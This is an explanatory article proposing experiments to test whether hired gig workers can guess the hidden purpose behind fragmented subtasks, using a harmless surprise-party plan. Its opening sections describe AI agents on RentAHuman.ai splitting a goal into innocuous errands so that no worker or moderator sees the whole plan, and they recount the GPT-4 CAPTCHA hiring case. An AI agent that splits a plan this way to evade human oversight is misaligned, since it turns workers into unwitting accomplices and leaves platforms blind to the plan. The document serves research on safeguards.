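# Experimental designs for testing whether paid workers guess the purpose behind a subtask

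## Why researchers would test what hired workers can guess

Online marketplaces for small jobs let one person hire many strangers for a few minutes' work each. The person hiring doesn't have to explain what the work is for, so someone who splits a plan into small enough jobs can get it all done without any worker learning what the plan was. An AI agent can now do this too. Such an agent is a program built on a language model that browses, sends messages and makes payments with little supervision.

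To find out how often workers guess a plan's overall goal without being told, researchers can hire people, give them pieces of a harmless plan, and ask what they think the work was for. The goal that workers aren't told is the *hidden purpose*. A *fragment* is one subtask of the plan as a worker sees it.

Someone planning a surprise retirement party for a librarian might hire three workers. One phones the library to confirm Friday's closing time, another asks a bakery the price of a cake for thirty, and the third photographs the reading room so that the organiser can decide where the tables go. The caller probably won't guess that there is a party, but a worker who did all three jobs might. An experiment would measure how often workers guess in each case.

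### How an AI agent hires a person

The best-known early case is a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 that made headlines in 2023. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone, although press accounts presented the hiring as the model's own idea.

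RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched in February 2026, needs no such staging. An AI agent can connect to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent can then search for workers by skill, place and hourly rate, post a job, and pay from money that the platform holds until the work is done. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The jobs at launch were mostly silly or dull. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes one that offered $100 for holding up a sign about being paid by an AI, and another that involved fetching a parcel from a post office.

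Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) published the first measurements of the site in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 active public listings, which offered 12,049 places for workers. The platform's server labels each listing by how the poster logged in. Posters used MCP for 47 listings and an API key for 52, so 99 listings (32.7%) came through what the researchers call programmatic channels. The other 204 came through the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid under $10.

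Mehta and Deshkumar warn against reading 32.7% as the share of jobs that AI agents posted, because a person can use an API key directly or approve each step taken through an MCP connection. They call the figure a lower bound because a bot that drives a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor, but it is a lower bound on automated access, not on autonomous AI. Their evidence of automation (one MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds) fits a simple script as well as an agent. Wilkins, in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, also found job-seekers using the board to advertise themselves within a week of launch.

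A worker may not know who is hiring or what the task is for. The platform's data field for the type of poster read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones, so it did not help workers tell who was hiring. The task description gives the immediate instructions but not the objective behind them. One automated system posted seven jobs that involved phoning an organisation, such as a public library, and sending the answers to a web address. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a request to check opening hours looks benign whatever the answers are used for.

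Even people who study listings can disagree about what one is for. In February, somebody offered to pay a stranger to hand a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. The listing gave a named place, an exact time and a specific target, and Mehta and Deshkumar, coding independently, both marked it as relevant to security. Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, reproduces the same listing as an example of what people post on the site for the meme value. Nobody seems to have asked the people who might have taken the job what they thought it was for.

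Platforms could screen listings themselves instead of relying on workers to notice abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules, such as one for requests to create accounts, and the rules flagged 52 listings with only one false positive. This result should be discounted somewhat because they wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on those same listings. Their counts are also inconsistent, since the six classes of abuse add up to at most 35 listings, but they report that the rules caught 51 abusive ones. A bigger limitation is that the rules apply to one listing at a time. All three of the librarian's party jobs would pass, and so would the parts of a more harmful plan if each looked ordinary by itself.

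*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a September survey, makes this point about marketplaces in general, arguing that filters have to reason about combinations of benign-looking steps. It also calls for replication on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from the February numbers. A later study of the site, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), covers the proof of work that listings demand rather than what workers understand.

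Written rules have the same problem. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids illegal, harmful and fraudulent uses of the marketplace. The *Content & Acceptable Use Policy* of Claw Earn, a small and much newer paid-task site, bans fraud and practices intended to mislead. A moderator who enforces such a rule from the text of a single listing has no more information than the worker does.

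### Innocent agents

In criminal law, an *innocent agent* is someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies this concept to people who take jobs from AI agents. Most crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. An innocent agent performs the act without the guilty state of mind, so courts hold whoever arranged it responsible instead. In one case Krook discusses, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but the wife was not guilty because she did not know the apple was poisoned.

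When an AI agent acts between the user and the hired worker, there may be nobody above the worker to convict. An AI system is not a legal person and, according to Krook, can't have criminal intent. He considers five scenarios, from an agent that oversteps a lawful instruction to a chain of agents that recruit one another, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. By his count, one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on somebody's knowledge, intent or negligence. In his analysis, the worker's liability depends on what they knew, with little variation across the scenarios.

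How much knowledge is enough? Krook cites an English ruling of 1950, *Johnson v. Youden*, under which a person who helps with an offence must "at least know the essential matters" that make it one. Vague unease falls short of that. But a worker who suspects something and takes care not to ask may be wilfully ignorant, and Krook thinks that wilful ignorance might count as a guilty mind. (His analysis is mostly of UK law, and other countries may draw these lines elsewhere.)

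What workers know also determines whether they can act as a safeguard. A worker who realises that an errand belongs to a harmful plan can decline it or report it, while one who doesn't will do the job well and collect the $25. This matters more on a marketplace where machines do the hiring. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary from July, describes an agent that divides one goal into many harmless-looking errands for separate anonymous workers. Payment is released automatically, and no human at the platform sees enough to understand what is going on. The workers may be the only people who look at the jobs.

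All of these writers more or less assume that the workers won't know what their task is for, but none of them measured it. Krook writes that a person given only one innocuous task from a larger plot would be unaware of the plot. Mehta and Deshkumar list plausible deniability among the features that set the marketplace apart from underground forums. The assumption is probably right for a single boring errand, but it looks much weaker for a worker who accepts four errands from the same account, or for a caterer who gets the question about the cake.

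Test results could inform both the law and platform policy. Krook expects that courts may come to impose a duty of care on hired workers, and he proposes strict liability (liability without proof of a guilty mind) for risks that have become common knowledge. Strict liability would punish people for bad luck if almost nobody can tell a fragment of a bad plan from ordinary gig work. But if most workers recognize the plan as bad by the third fragment, a duty to stop and ask would be reasonable, and platforms would have a reason to give workers somewhere to report their doubts.

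### What an experiment would vary

Researchers have to distinguish three kinds of detection. *Noticing* means believing that the job serves a purpose other than the stated one. *Naming* means stating the hidden purpose correctly, under a scoring rule fixed in advance. *Acting* means asking questions, refusing, stopping or reporting the job. These need separate measures because a worker can notice a hidden purpose without being able to name it, or name it exactly and still continue the job.

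Some workers will suspect a hidden purpose in almost any task, so the number who report one means little without a comparison. Researchers can get that comparison from a *matched control task*, a near-identical subtask from a plan with no hidden purpose, such as calling the library for its opening hours because a directory needs them. A worker who reports a hidden purpose there has raised a *false alarm*. If 30% of workers suspect something in the party job and 28% suspect something in the directory job, they have shown almost no ability to detect the hidden purpose.

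Four factors should change how often workers detect the purpose. *Specificity* is how much detail the instructions give about objects, places, times and standards. The *number of fragments* is how many pieces of the same plan each worker sees. The *cover story* is the reason workers are given for the job instead of the hidden purpose. *Expertise* is how much a worker already knows about the kind of activity the plan involves.

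Researchers could not separate these factors by watching real marketplaces, because workers pick their own jobs. Suspicious people may avoid vague listings, and caterers may choose jobs about cakes. Researchers therefore use *random assignment*, in which chance decides which version of the job each worker gets. With enough workers, the groups differ only by luck in suspicion, experience and everything else, so a clear difference in guessing must come from the version. Researchers can randomly assign three of the four factors, but not expertise, which workers already have. A gap in guessing between caterers and everybody else could therefore reflect other differences between the two groups.

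In a *between-worker* comparison, each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups. In a *within-worker* comparison, each person does several versions and the researchers compare that person's answers. Within-worker designs usually need fewer participants, because a habitually suspicious worker is suspicious in every version and the habit cancels out. But once somebody has asked a worker what a job was really for, the worker will look for a hidden purpose in the next one. Any question about guesses can therefore spoil later answers, so between-worker comparisons are better for most research on this subject.

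In drug testing, a *dose-response curve* plots the share of people who respond to a drug against the dose they receive, using groups given different doses. A *detection curve* plots the share of workers who detect a plan against how much of it they see. For example, with invented numbers, 4% of workers might name the librarian's party after seeing one fragment, 10% after two, 55% after three and 80% after six. The curve's *floor* is the detection rate it approaches when workers see almost nothing, and its *ceiling* is the rate it approaches when they see almost everything. The ceiling could well be below 100%, because some people never wonder what a job is for.

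A platform can learn more from the shape of the curve than from an average. A jump between two fragments and three, as in the invented numbers, would suggest a practical limit on how many jobs one account can give the same worker before they have a fair chance of seeing the plan. If the curve climbed slowly and evenly, there would be no obvious place to set that limit.

No published experiment seems to have varied the four factors together. A search of preprints found none, though it could have missed a study in a psychology journal. The full design is therefore a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested in other fields, including in experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2014. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), an AI safety framework for measuring how much AI adds to people's capacity to do harm, recommends several conditions with separate baselines. It also recommends that researchers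 specify beforehand which circumstances are most likely to change the result, and vary them where they can. Only some of this advice applies here, because the framework deals with people who know what they are trying to do.

It is worth varying all the factors in one experiment because their effects may depend on one another. A worker might believe a cover story about a library directory after making one phone call but doubt it after also pricing a cake, and a caterer might doubt it sooner than a student would. Separate experiments on each factor would miss these interactions. But two settings for each of four factors already make sixteen combinations, and estimating a dose-response curve takes more than two doses, so the number of workers to recruit and pay grows quickly. The cost may be one reason why nobody appears to have run the full experiment.

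## Noticing, naming and refusing: what counts as detection

Researchers have to decide which outcome they mean by "detection" before they can say how common it is, because a worker can notice something odd about a task and still complete it. For example, a worker paid to phone a library about Friday's closing time might wonder why a stranger would pay for something printed on the library's door, but send in the answer anyway. A platform that counts only refusals and reports would record no detection.

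### How the three outcomes come apart

A worker has noticed a hidden purpose if they think the stated reason for a job is false or leaves out the main point. Being curious about what the job is for isn't enough, because workers often don't know the purpose of honest jobs either. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a study of people who label text for language research, wanted more information about how their labels would be used.

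A worker can notice that a task has a hidden purpose and still guess the purpose wrong. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to download a program and run it for an hour. The cover story was a fictitious "CMU Distributed Computing Project". The program ran a timer and sent back some details about the computer. The real aim was to find out how little money it takes to get people to run unknown software. On a site where workers review requesters, one user claimed that the program was a port scanner, a tool that probes computers for open network connections. He had noticed a hidden purpose but named the wrong one, and he was happy to go along with it for the money rather than refuse.

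Workers also refuse jobs without having guessed their purpose. A requester on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work without paying for it, and the worker then loses time and reputation as well as the fee. *Taking A HIT* (2016) collected 1,092 comments from workers about the platform's participation agreement, and 437 of them dealt with this risk. A worker who turns down the library call because the requester is new may just be protecting their record. Vague instructions can also lead to refusals, since the workers surveyed in 2023 judged a requester's reliability partly by how clear the task was. An experimenter who makes a subtask vaguer could therefore get more refusals while making the hidden purpose harder to name.

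In February a WIRED reporter, Reece Rogers, came close to noticing, naming and refusing a hidden purpose on RentAHuman. He accepted $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic, and the job turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI startup. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that he felt "a bit hoodwinked" and ignored the follow-up message. Both that article and The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* report that the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. Futurism doesn't make clear whether Rogers worked out the purpose himself or somebody told him. An experimenter would have to know, because a worker who reads the purpose in a message hasn't named it in any useful sense. Rogers was also a reporter looking for a story, so he was probably more alert than most workers.

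Platforms should worry most about workers who name the purpose and carry on. In *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, Harris and Srinivasan first ran a survey in which crowd workers said they were reluctant to do unethical tasks, then an experiment on what might encourage workers to violate privacy norms *knowingly*. The two steps measure different things, because a survey records only whether workers say they would refuse a job, and whether they actually do has to be observed.

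### Hiring workers to attack another task

Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, did observe it. They wanted to know whether someone could hire Mechanical Turk workers to attack another requester's task there, so they built both tasks themselves and posted them under different names. The *attack task* sent workers through a link to the *target task*, which asked them to type the text shown in an image. Workers then returned to the attack task to finish it and get paid. Each task paid 5 cents, and 1,140 different people took part, at least 140 in each condition.

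The main measure was the return rate, the share of workers who went back and completed the attack task after completing the target task. In the baseline condition, workers only had to click "done" in the attack task after the target task. One study then asked workers to copy information from the target task, and the other told them what answer to give there.

| Condition | Image in the target task | What the attack task asked for | Return rate |
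|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Text to type | A click on "done" | 73.8% |
| Copying, innocent | Computer-drawn credit card, obviously fake | The text on the card | 62.1% |
| Copying, malicious | Photograph of a real-looking card, also fake | The text on the card | 32.8% |
| Changing an answer, innocent | Unclear handwriting of the word "fun" | Typing "sun" | 75.0% |
| Changing an answer, malicious | Clear handwriting of the word "length" | Typing "sun" | Significantly lower (p < 0.0001) |

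The real-looking card cut the return rate by 29 percentage points compared with the obviously fake one. About a third of workers still accepted 5 cents to send back what looked like somebody's credit card details.

In the second study, the innocent instruction had no visible effect on the return rate (75.0% against 73.8%), but it affected the answers. Without instructions, workers most often read the unclear word as "gun". When the attack task included an instruction to type "sun", "sun" became the most common answer. When the word was plainly "length", 28% of those who saw it typed "sun" as instructed, and the rest typed the correct word.

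Lasecki and colleagues conclude that workers are as willing to do an attack task that looks innocent as one that attacks nothing. The copying study supports this only weakly. They report that the difference between 62.1% and 73.8% was not significant (p > 0.1), but a standard test on two groups of 140 gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the groups may have been smaller. The fake card also had a significantly lower return rate than a version that used handwriting, which had a rate of 78% (p < 0.01). Perhaps even an obviously fake card put some workers off, but the drop for the real-looking card is too large for that possibility to matter much.

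### What the return rates leave open

The researchers say the lower return rates suggest that "some crowd workers can recognize the attack and object to it". That's plausible, but the researchers measured what workers completed, not what they believed, and they acknowledge that the results don't show exactly why the rates differed.

Other explanations are possible. A worker who saw the real-looking card might have suspected theft or a test of honesty, or might have found a photograph harder to read than a drawing. A worker told to type "sun" for "length" had a financial reason to refuse, since the target task's requester could reject a wrong answer, and the worker could see that the answer was wrong without any idea of what the attack was for. Some of the workers who typed "length" may have quietly disobeyed, while others may have forgotten the instruction.

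A little algebra shows how much room this leaves. Let $n$ be the share of workers who notice something wrong, $a$ the share of those workers who don't return, and $b$ the share of everybody else who don't return. For the real-looking card, 67.2% of workers did not return, so

$$na + (1-n)b = 0.672.$$

That is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose that workers who noticed nothing dropped out as often as workers who saw the fake card, so that $b = 0.379$. Then it could be that 47% of workers noticed and all of them left, or that all workers noticed and a third went ahead anyway. In the first case, a platform would want to help workers recognize an attack. In the second, workers already recognize it, so the platform would have to change what they gain or lose by taking part. The 47% is not a firm minimum, because it falls if the photograph drove away workers who suspected nothing.

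The experiments also required very little inference. Each worker saw both halves of the attack, and the credit card was visible in the image. The researchers varied how harmful the job looked, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to visible harm than of whether they can work out a plan from fragments. The researchers also discuss attackers who piece together many small leaks, but they did not test that.

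### The questions that would have separated the outcomes

Three questions after the job would have settled most of this. What did you think the job was for? While you were doing it, did you believe it had a purpose other than the one you were given? Why did you finish it, or why did you stop? The first can be scored for naming, the second records noticing, and the third distinguishes workers who objected from workers who lost the link. (Their wording and order can change the answers, which is a problem of its own.)

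The most important answers would come from the workers who left. Lasecki and colleagues ran both the target task and the attack task, so they had some contact with workers who never returned. They could have invited everyone who completed the target task to a separately paid survey after the time limit for returning had passed. Asking earlier could have planted the suspicion the survey was meant to measure.

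The same researchers did add exit interviews in a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015). Again, about a third of workers were willing to give potentially sensitive information, and higher pay for the attack task doubled that share. Higher pay presumably doesn't make a credit card harder to recognize. If so, the extra compliance came from workers who would have recognized the problem at either pay level, and the refusal rate at any one level doesn't reliably show how many people noticed.

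Christin and colleagues found something similar by combining behaviour with a survey. They raised the fee for running their program from 1 cent to $1 over five weeks, and the share of people viewing the task who ran the program rose from 22% to 43%. Workers who had finished could then earn a 50-cent bonus by answering questions. Of the 513 who did, around 70% understood that running unknown programs downloaded from the internet was dangerous. On a five-point scale, workers paid 10 cents or less rated the danger of running programs from Mechanical Turk at 2.43 on average, while those paid 50 cents or more rated it at 2.92. The better-paid workers were more likely to take the risk even though they were more aware of it, so a researcher who recorded only behaviour might have concluded that they were worse at seeing danger.

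This survey has two gaps that a detection experiment should avoid. It left out everybody who refused, so nobody knows whether they were more worried or just couldn't be bothered to download anything. It also measured whether workers thought unknown programs were dangerous in general, not whether they believed this one had a hidden purpose. A worker could give the highest danger rating and still believe everything they were told about distributed computing.

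### Choosing the outcome to fit the question

Naming is the outcome to use when the question is what workers can infer from the fragments they see. Workers have to state a specific purpose, so a habitually suspicious worker can't score well by suspecting everything. Naming is also closest to the legal standard in the English case that Krook cites, under which a helper must know the essential matters of an offence. But a worker who names the purpose correctly when asked may not have noticed anything beforehand. For example, someone might first think about what the call to the library was really for when asked about it, and answer "a party?"

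Noticing is the better measure for early warning. If several workers reported vague doubts about jobs from the same account, a platform could have a moderator review all of that account's jobs together, even if none of the workers could name the plan. But noticing can also produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs belonged to plans with a hidden purpose, and workers noticed something in 60% of those and raised a false alarm in 20% of the rest, the moderator would get 60 correct warnings and 1,980 wrong ones.

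Workers who see through a plan can stop it only if some of them refuse to do the job. But some workers drop out of any job. In the baseline condition of the 2014 experiments, 26.2% of workers did not return even though there was nothing to object to, so it would be wrong to count them as having refused an attack.

Acting is also the hardest of the three to study with harmless plans. Hardly anybody would refuse to help with a librarian's retirement party, and a worker who guesses the party and still prices the cake gives no evidence of what they would do if the plan were a burglary. Lasecki and colleagues partly got around this by using a fake card, so that the job looked harmful but harmed nobody. When the hidden purpose is clearly pleasant, refusals will probably be rare, and it makes more sense to count workers who ask the requester what the job is for or who use a button for raising concerns.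 Those counts still shouldn't be used to predict how many people would stop a harmful plan.

The sensible design is to record noticing, naming and refusing for every worker who was assigned a job, including those who quit. Refusing should be recorded first because it happens before anyone asks the worker a question. This design is a proposal, as neither the 2014 experiments nor the study by Christin and colleagues measured all three.

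Researchers should also declare one primary outcome before they collect data. Otherwise they can test all three and present whichever one reached significance as the main result. With three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The three outcomes are not independent, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. For an experiment on fragments and cover stories, the primary outcome should be naming, because the main question is what workers can infer, and a harmless plan doesn't weaken naming as a measure the way it weakens acting.

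The results should still include the other two outcomes, reported for each worker as well as in totals. If 40% of workers name the plan and 40% ask a question or stop, these could be the same people or two groups that barely overlap. If they are the same people, understanding the plan probably leads workers to do something about it. If the groups barely overlap, most of the workers who understood the plan kept working.

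## Building harmless test plans and varying how specific each subtask is

To count the workers who name a hidden purpose, researchers need a plan that has one right answer and that nobody minds helping with. The librarian's retirement party is suitable if the organiser splits it into more jobs. The design below is also a proposal.

### The party and the staff lunch

Each hired worker does one of the jobs in the left column of this table. The right column lists the matched control tasks, which come from a staff lunch the library has already announced.

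| Surprise retirement party | Announced staff lunch |
|---|---|
| Measure a function room | Measure a function room |
| Order a cake for 40 | Order a cake for 40 |
| Scan old staff photographs | Scan current staff photographs |
| Collect signatures on a blank card | Collect signatures on a sign-up sheet |
| Hire a microphone | Hire a microphone |
| Ask when one employee will be out | Ask when one caretaker will be in |
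| Buy bunting | Buy paper tablecloths |
| Book a taxi for one person | Book a minibus for ten people |

Workers on both plans get the same reason for the job, "errands for the library". That reason describes the lunch fairly but leaves out the party's purpose.

Three of the jobs are identical in both plans at this level of detail. A worker who knows only that someone wants a microphone can't tell whether it is for a party or a lunch, so suspicion should be equally common in both plans. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, there is a problem with the assignment or the scoring.

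The other five pairs should differ only in the detail that might give the party away. That is why the lunch worker also asks about one person's movements. Asking a stranger about somebody's whereabouts can feel intrusive whatever the reason, and if only the party workers had to do it, some of them would be uneasy for reasons that have nothing to do with a party. (How to subtract false alarms from correct guesses is a matter for the scoring.)

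Some later questions will ask people to choose from a fixed list of purposes. The eight options could be a surprise retirement party (the correct answer), an announced staff lunch, an exhibition on the library's history, a memorial for a former colleague, a talk by a visiting author, a charity quiz, a welcome for a new manager, and a refit of the function room. Each wrong answer has to fit several of the jobs, or people could pick the party by elimination. A microphone and a taxi for one passenger fit the author's talk, and old photographs fit the exhibition or the memorial.

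### Why one plan is not enough

If half the workers recognized the surprise party, they might be good at inferring plans from fragments, or they might just have seen a lot of surprise parties in films. An experiment with only one plan can't separate these explanations.

Each plan is a *stimulus*, the psychological term for whatever participants respond to. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using too few stimuli limits how far a result generalizes and also threatens construct validity, which is whether the experiment measures what the researchers think it measures.

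In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the person did it on purpose. The published result, averaged over 20 pairs of short scenarios, supported the hypothesis, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect, and only 11 were individually significant. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting in order to help him, which isn't what the experiment was about.

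Adding workers can't make up for testing too few plans. Suppose that adding detail to a job raises the naming rate by an amount that varies between plans, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The result from a single plan then has a standard error of at least 10 points as an estimate for plans in general, even with a million workers. With eight plans, this part of the error falls to $10/\sqrt{8} \approx 3.5$ points.

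Six to ten plans looks realistic. Simonsohn thinks that five to ten stimuli are plenty in many situations, with the aim of seeing whether they give similar results and finding the ones that work for the wrong reason. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations of statistical power in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 stimuli. The usual objection to using 100 is that participants get tired, and one remedy is to give each person only some of them. Fatigue wouldn't be a problem here, because each worker would see only one plan, but writing that many plans would be. Eight jobs at four levels of detail, each with a control, make 64 texts per plan, so 100 plans would need 6,400.

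Researchers should choose plans systematically rather than use only the ones they happen to think of. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), by Simonsohn and two colleagues, proposes a procedure for this called Mix-and-Match, which selects stimuli from different categories in a way others can reproduce. In a study of hidden purposes, the researchers could cross the kind of plan (a party, a gift, a performance, a game) with the setting (a workplace, a school, a street) and draw plans from the combinations by a written rule. That might give them a treasure hunt at a school and a scrapbook for a neighbour's birthday. They should then show the results for each plan next to the average, because the average alone would hide it if workers guessed the purpose of every party but none of the treasure hunts.

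### What a party cannot test

With harmless plans alone, researchers can't find out whether workers recognize harm, and the results could mislead in either direction. Workers might spot a burglary sooner than a party because danger gets their attention, or later because they would settle on a party as the likely explanation for many odd errands. Simonsohn's reanalysis gives a small reason for caution, because the one scenario with a pleasant secret, in which a woman surprises her husband with opera tickets, came out in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. He speculates that this is because there was nothing immoral about it.

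A mildly objectionable purpose would help somewhat. For example, a fictional café might plan to pay forty people to pose as customers and queue outside on its opening day. One worker measures the pavement, another asks when the street is busiest, and a third buys forty plain coats. The matched control adds a sign identifying the queue as an advertisement, so the two plans differ only in the deception. The stunt never takes place, but the researchers would still need ethical review because they are misleading the workers about it.

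Undisclosed advertising is realistic enough, as the reporter with the flowers found. Some workers would object to the café's plan, so refusals and questions would be more informative than they are for a party. A separate group should rate how objectionable the plan seems, because if most people don't mind a fake queue, the plan is no more useful here than a party. Even a plan that most people dislike would provide little evidence about how workers would respond to a dangerous one.

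### A ladder of detail

Specificity needs fixed levels before anyone can vary it. A simple ladder has four rungs: the bare action, details of the object, a place and time, and a standard that the work has to meet. Each rung keeps everything from the rungs below it. For the cake, the additions could be these:

| Rung | Party | Lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Bare action | Order a cake. | Order a cake. |
| Object details | It should serve 40 and have the number 35 in icing. | It should serve 40 and have the library's logo in icing. |
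| Place and time | The bakery should deliver it to the back door at 3:30 on Friday. | The bakery should deliver it to the front desk at 12:30 on Friday. |
| Acceptance standard | We pay if the bakery confirms a plain box and agrees not to phone. | We pay if the bakery confirms a strong box and lists the ingredients. |

Workers on the lowest rung get identical instructions in both plans. The instructions differ from the second rung up, and by the fourth, a worker on the party plan has some reason to wonder who the cake is being kept secret from.

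The rungs draw on research about unclear instructions. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) sorts ambiguities into those about the input (what the worker is dealing with), the process (how to do the work) and the output (what to hand in). *Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment* (Nouri, Prakash and colleagues, 2023) lists eight narrower flaws, including missing definitions, steps and acceptance criteria. Designers can use either list to check that a rung contains what it should and nothing from the rung above.

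The top rung's acceptance standard is unusual in practice. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, sampled 135 Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different requester, and found that 77% of the requesters did not explain their criteria for accepting or rejecting work. Workers might therefore find any acceptance standard a little odd, which is another reason to put one of the same length in the control.

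Even the least specific version of a subtask can convey more than it states, because workers fill gaps by guessing what the requester wants. Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 search tasks and paid workers a bonus for guessing what the requester had meant. When workers had to proceed on their own guess, they resolved 13 of the ambiguities by posting questions with suggested answers, or 10 by editing the instructions. When a requester replied within minutes, they resolved 25 and 24. Workers got most of the ambiguities wrong even though they concerned small details, such as which currency to use for the price of a phone. This suggests that workers may also struggle to guess a whole plan, although a plan leaves more clues than a missing currency.

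The current ladder has a flaw because its higher rungs give different details as well as more of them. If workers name the purpose much more often at the third rung, the cause could be the amount of information or just the mention of the back door. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. People who learn one fact about a situation revise their beliefs about others. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy also change their minds about where it is. A worker who reads "back door" may revise their opinion of the requester's honesty as well as their idea of what the cake is for.

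The researchers could write a second version of each party text with details that are just as exact but reveal nothing about the purpose, such as a delivery to the front desk at 3:30. If these neutral details raise suspicion, specificity itself is part of the cause. The researchers could also add one kind of detail at a time to the bare action. For the cake, this means two extra texts, one adding only the place and time and the other adding only the acceptance standard. Wu and Quinn used this design, writing a control version of one task that broke seven common guidelines and seven other versions that each followed only one.

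### Keeping length and difficulty constant

Wu and Quinn's experiment did not control length. The version that explained the acceptance criteria had 199 words, while the other versions averaged about 91. The share of viewers who accepted the job was 45 percentage points lower for the long version than for the control. No other version's acceptance rate differed significantly from the control's, and Wu and Quinn suspect that the long version's length put workers off. Only 15 workers completed each version, so the 45-point difference is a rough estimate.

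A difference like that would bias a study of hidden purposes. If half the workers skipped the top rung because it was long, those who stayed would be more patient on average, and patient people may also be better at noticing things. Researchers can avoid this by showing everyone the same short listing and assigning the rung only after a worker accepts. They should still count the workers who leave after the rung is assigned.

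The texts should also be equally long, which means padding the lower rungs, but padding may change how people read the rest. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues) tested this with a survey experiment on trade deals. Participants read either a short version, one with "filler" (background that shouldn't affect the answer), or one with "charged" background that might. Charged background significantly weakened the effect under study, while filler did not. But extra text of this kind also made people worse at remembering the detail that the experiment varied.

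The padding should therefore be as dull as possible, such as an explanation of how to upload a receipt or when payment arrives. It should come after the instructions, and every version should have the same number of words. Some workers will still forget the clue about the back door. A final recall question, asked after all the questions about purpose, would show whether a worker who didn't guess the party had forgotten the clue or had remembered it but drawn no conclusion from it.

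Reading difficulty is harder to measure. Standard readability formulas use features such as sentence and word length, so software can check every text in seconds, but they don't measure whether a worker understands what to do. In *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) had five workers rate each of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks on five-point scales for goal clarity (whether the desired outcome is clear) and role clarity (whether the steps are clear). Clarity didn't correlate with complexity, so researchers can't assume that a simple task has clear instructions.

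"Goal" in this sense means what the worker should produce, and a job description can make that clear without explaining why anyone wants it. One user of the writing tool built by Nouri and colleagues expanded a description of a writing job from 12 words to 96. The new version covers the word count, format and terms of payment, but a reader still can't tell who wants the writing or why.

The least specific instructions can also be unclear. "Order a cake" is vague, and vague instructions make workers doubt the requester. Researchers can make the instructions clear without making them specific by giving the worker a free choice: "Order a cake. Any size, flavour and bakery will do." This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a requester who doesn't care what kind of cake arrives is also slightly strange. A separate group can then rate the goal and role clarity of every text, and the researchers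 can rewrite any whose ratings stand out.

### Measuring how much a job gives away

The ladder ranks the texts but doesn't show how much each one reveals. The step from "cake" to "cake with a 35 on it" may reveal far more than the step from there to the back door, and bunting may reveal more on the lowest rung than a microphone does on the highest. Researchers can put all the texts on one scale by having a separate group, called a *norming sample*, rate them before the main experiment. Brutger and colleagues did something similar in a pilot study that tested which of 11 countries people found believable in their scenario.

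Each person in the norming sample reads one version of a job and chooses the likeliest of the eight candidate purposes. The spread of their choices can be measured as *entropy*, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. If $p_i$ is the share of raters who choose purpose $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

When all eight purposes are equally likely, each $p_i$ is 0.125 and $H$ is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of eight. Now suppose that half of the raters choose the party after reading about the cake, and the rest spread evenly over the other seven purposes. Then

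$$H = -0.5\log_2 0.5 \;-\; 7 \times \frac{0.5}{7}\log_2\frac{0.5}{7} \approx 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 \text{ bits}.$$

The text has reduced the uncertainty by only 0.6 bits. But the share choosing the true purpose has gone from 12.5% to 50%, so it has doubled twice, and the evidence for the true purpose is

$$\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.125} = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

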